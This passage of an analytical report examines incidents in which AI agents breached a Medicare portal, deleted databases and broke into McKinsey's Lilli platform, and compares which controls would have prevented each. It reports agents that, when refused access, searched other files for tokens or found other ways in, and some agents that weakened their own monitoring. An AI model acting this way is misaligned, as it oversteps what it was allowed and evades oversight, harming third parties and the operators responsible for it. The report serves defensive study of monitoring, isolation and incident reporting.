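OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks but not a novel incident like this one.

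The review recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that acceptance creates no new duty yet.

Without such a duty, outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to disclose or what journalists find. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in another incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it.

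### Which controls could have stopped it?

OpenAI must have kept usable logs, or its review couldn't have found the breach. But nobody read them in time to prevent the harm. Software can easily count refused requests, and a rule that paused the agent after several refusals might have prevented the breach.

Investigating alerts gets harder as the number of runs grows. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in 10,000 triggered an alert, a billion runs would produce 100,000 alerts, far too many for people to investigate promptly. The software would have to stop the agent before anyone investigated. At the bank, one alert per 1,000 applications would mean two a day, which one employee could check.

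A list of approved websites would have done little, since anyone setting up research on health spending would probably include the Medicare statistics portal. Isolation is more promising, because an agent working with saved copies of web pages couldn't have reached the portal, though its information would have been less current. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, advises organisations to isolate agents and to increase their autonomy only as assurance improves.

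In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also publicly warned about a test in which OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The warning came several weeks after the Medicare breach, but apparently before OpenAI knew of the breach.

Monitoring, like the log and the off switch, has to be out of the agent's reach. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. PocketOS's experience suggests that a company must also keep the credentials for these controls out of any file the agent can read.

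### Who answers to the third party?

OpenAI both developed and used the agent, so there was no question of which company was responsible. When a bank uses an agent, another company has usually developed it. Suppose the loan agent tries to check an applicant's salary on her employer's payroll site, is refused access and finds another way in. The bank chose the task and gave the agent internet access. The supplier trained the model and may know of similar behaviour at other customers. The employer has no contract with either of them and can't see the agent's logs.

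The frameworks from KPMG, McKinsey and IMDA are mostly written for the company that deploys the agent, which can set permissions and require approvals. The employer can only secure its own site and make sure someone reads its warnings. The bank should therefore notify the employer directly as soon as it suspects a breach, without waiting for the supplier to finish investigating. Its contract should also require the supplier to report similar incidents elsewhere, because they won't appear in the bank's own logs.

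Criminal law may not help the employer much if nobody intended the agent to break in. The Australian government promised to seek advice on whether the actions of OpenAI's agent involved any offence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company liable for not taking reasonable precautions, whatever it intended.

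The portal's own security mattered as well. Fixing its flaw would have prevented this breach, although that doesn't excuse OpenAI. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the government had told agencies to fix long-neglected security basics before the breach. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it afterwards ordered departments to review outdated systems urgently.

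### How much depends on ordinary security?

In March 2026, the security company CodeWall reported that its autonomous agent had broken into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. According to the AI Incident Database's *Lilli* page, CodeWall said the agent could read and change data in live systems, and that the flaw exposed chat messages, files, user accounts and prompts. McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data.

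The vulnerability was real, but it is uncertain how far CodeWall's agent got. McKinsey's statement covers client data and doesn't address whether an intruder could have changed the prompts. CodeWall has an interest in a dramatic result and McKinsey in a reassuring one.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, Michael D'Angelo argues that the Lilli break-in was an ordinary failure of application security. On the public evidence, CodeWall's agent got in through the software around the language model without needing to trick the model. Testing Lilli with prompt injections would therefore have missed the problem. A conventional security test and an authorisation check on every request would probably have prevented the break-in.

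The alleged access to prompts is the most serious part for a company that uses agents. Hidden text in a payslip affects one application, but if an intruder could add the same text to the loan agent's standing instructions, it would affect all 2,000 applications a day. The bank's change controls might not detect this, because no employee would have released a new version. The bank could have a separate program compare the live instructions with the approved text every few minutes and halt the agent if they differ.

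Limited tokens, separate backups and up-to-date web software would have prevented or reduced most of the harm in these cases, and companies needed all three long before they had agents. But the agents also contributed, because in both the PocketOS and Medicare cases the agent met an obstacle and looked for another way to finish its task. A script for managing domains doesn't search other files for a token when its login fails.

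A bank can test for this in a copy of its system. It could cancel the loan agent's access to the credit bureau halfway through a case and leave a decoy token in a nearby file. The agent should stop and alert a person. As with the auditors' samples, 59 independent runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5% under those conditions. The bank could also leave decoy tokens in its live systems, with an alarm that sounds if anyone uses one.

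### What a few public cases can support

Publicly reported failures are a poor sample of all failures, because deleted databases and government breaches make news, while many wrongly refused loans may go unnoticed. None of these cases involved an unfair decision about a person, which is one of the loan agent's main risks.

The record also leaves out failures that controls prevented. Suppose agents at 1,000 companies tried to delete a live database, and a confirmation step stopped 990 of them. The public would hear only about the other ten and might conclude that confirmation doesn't work. The cases can show how a failure happened, but not how often such failures happen or how much a control reduces them.

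Most of the evidence comes from interested parties. Crane was angry at his suppliers and had contacted lawyers, Railway wants customers to keep using agents on its platform, and OpenAI faces possible new laws. Their accounts are most credible where they agree or where one of them admits a fault, as Railway did about the missing delay.

The table entries are judgements about what each control would probably have done. Those about delayed deletion are the firmest, and those about monitoring depend heavily on how quickly the software reacts.

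| Control | Replit database | PocketOS database | Medicare portal | Lilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent | In place, but failed | In place, but failed | Unknown | Irrelevant |
| Access limited to the task | Prevented | Prevented, if the token could only change domains | Little effect, because the task needed the internet | Prevented |
| Separate test and live systems | Prevented | In place, but the token worked in both | Prevented, if the agent used only saved pages | Irrelevant |
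| Approval that software enforces | Prevented | Prevented | Perhaps prevented, if refusals triggered it | Irrelevant |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Limited | Limited | Irrelevant | Limited damage to prompts, but not disclosure |
| Live monitoring with an automatic stop | Probably too slow | Too slow | Limited, perhaps prevented | Limited |
| Logs | Recorded | Recorded | In place; recorded the breach, but OpenAI noticed weeks later | Recorded |
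| Fast notice to the affected party | Little effect | Little effect | Shortened the exposure, but didn't prevent the breach | In place; McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours of confirming it |
| Security testing of the system that the agent reached | Perhaps prevented | Perhaps prevented, by revealing the missing delay | Prevented | Prevented |
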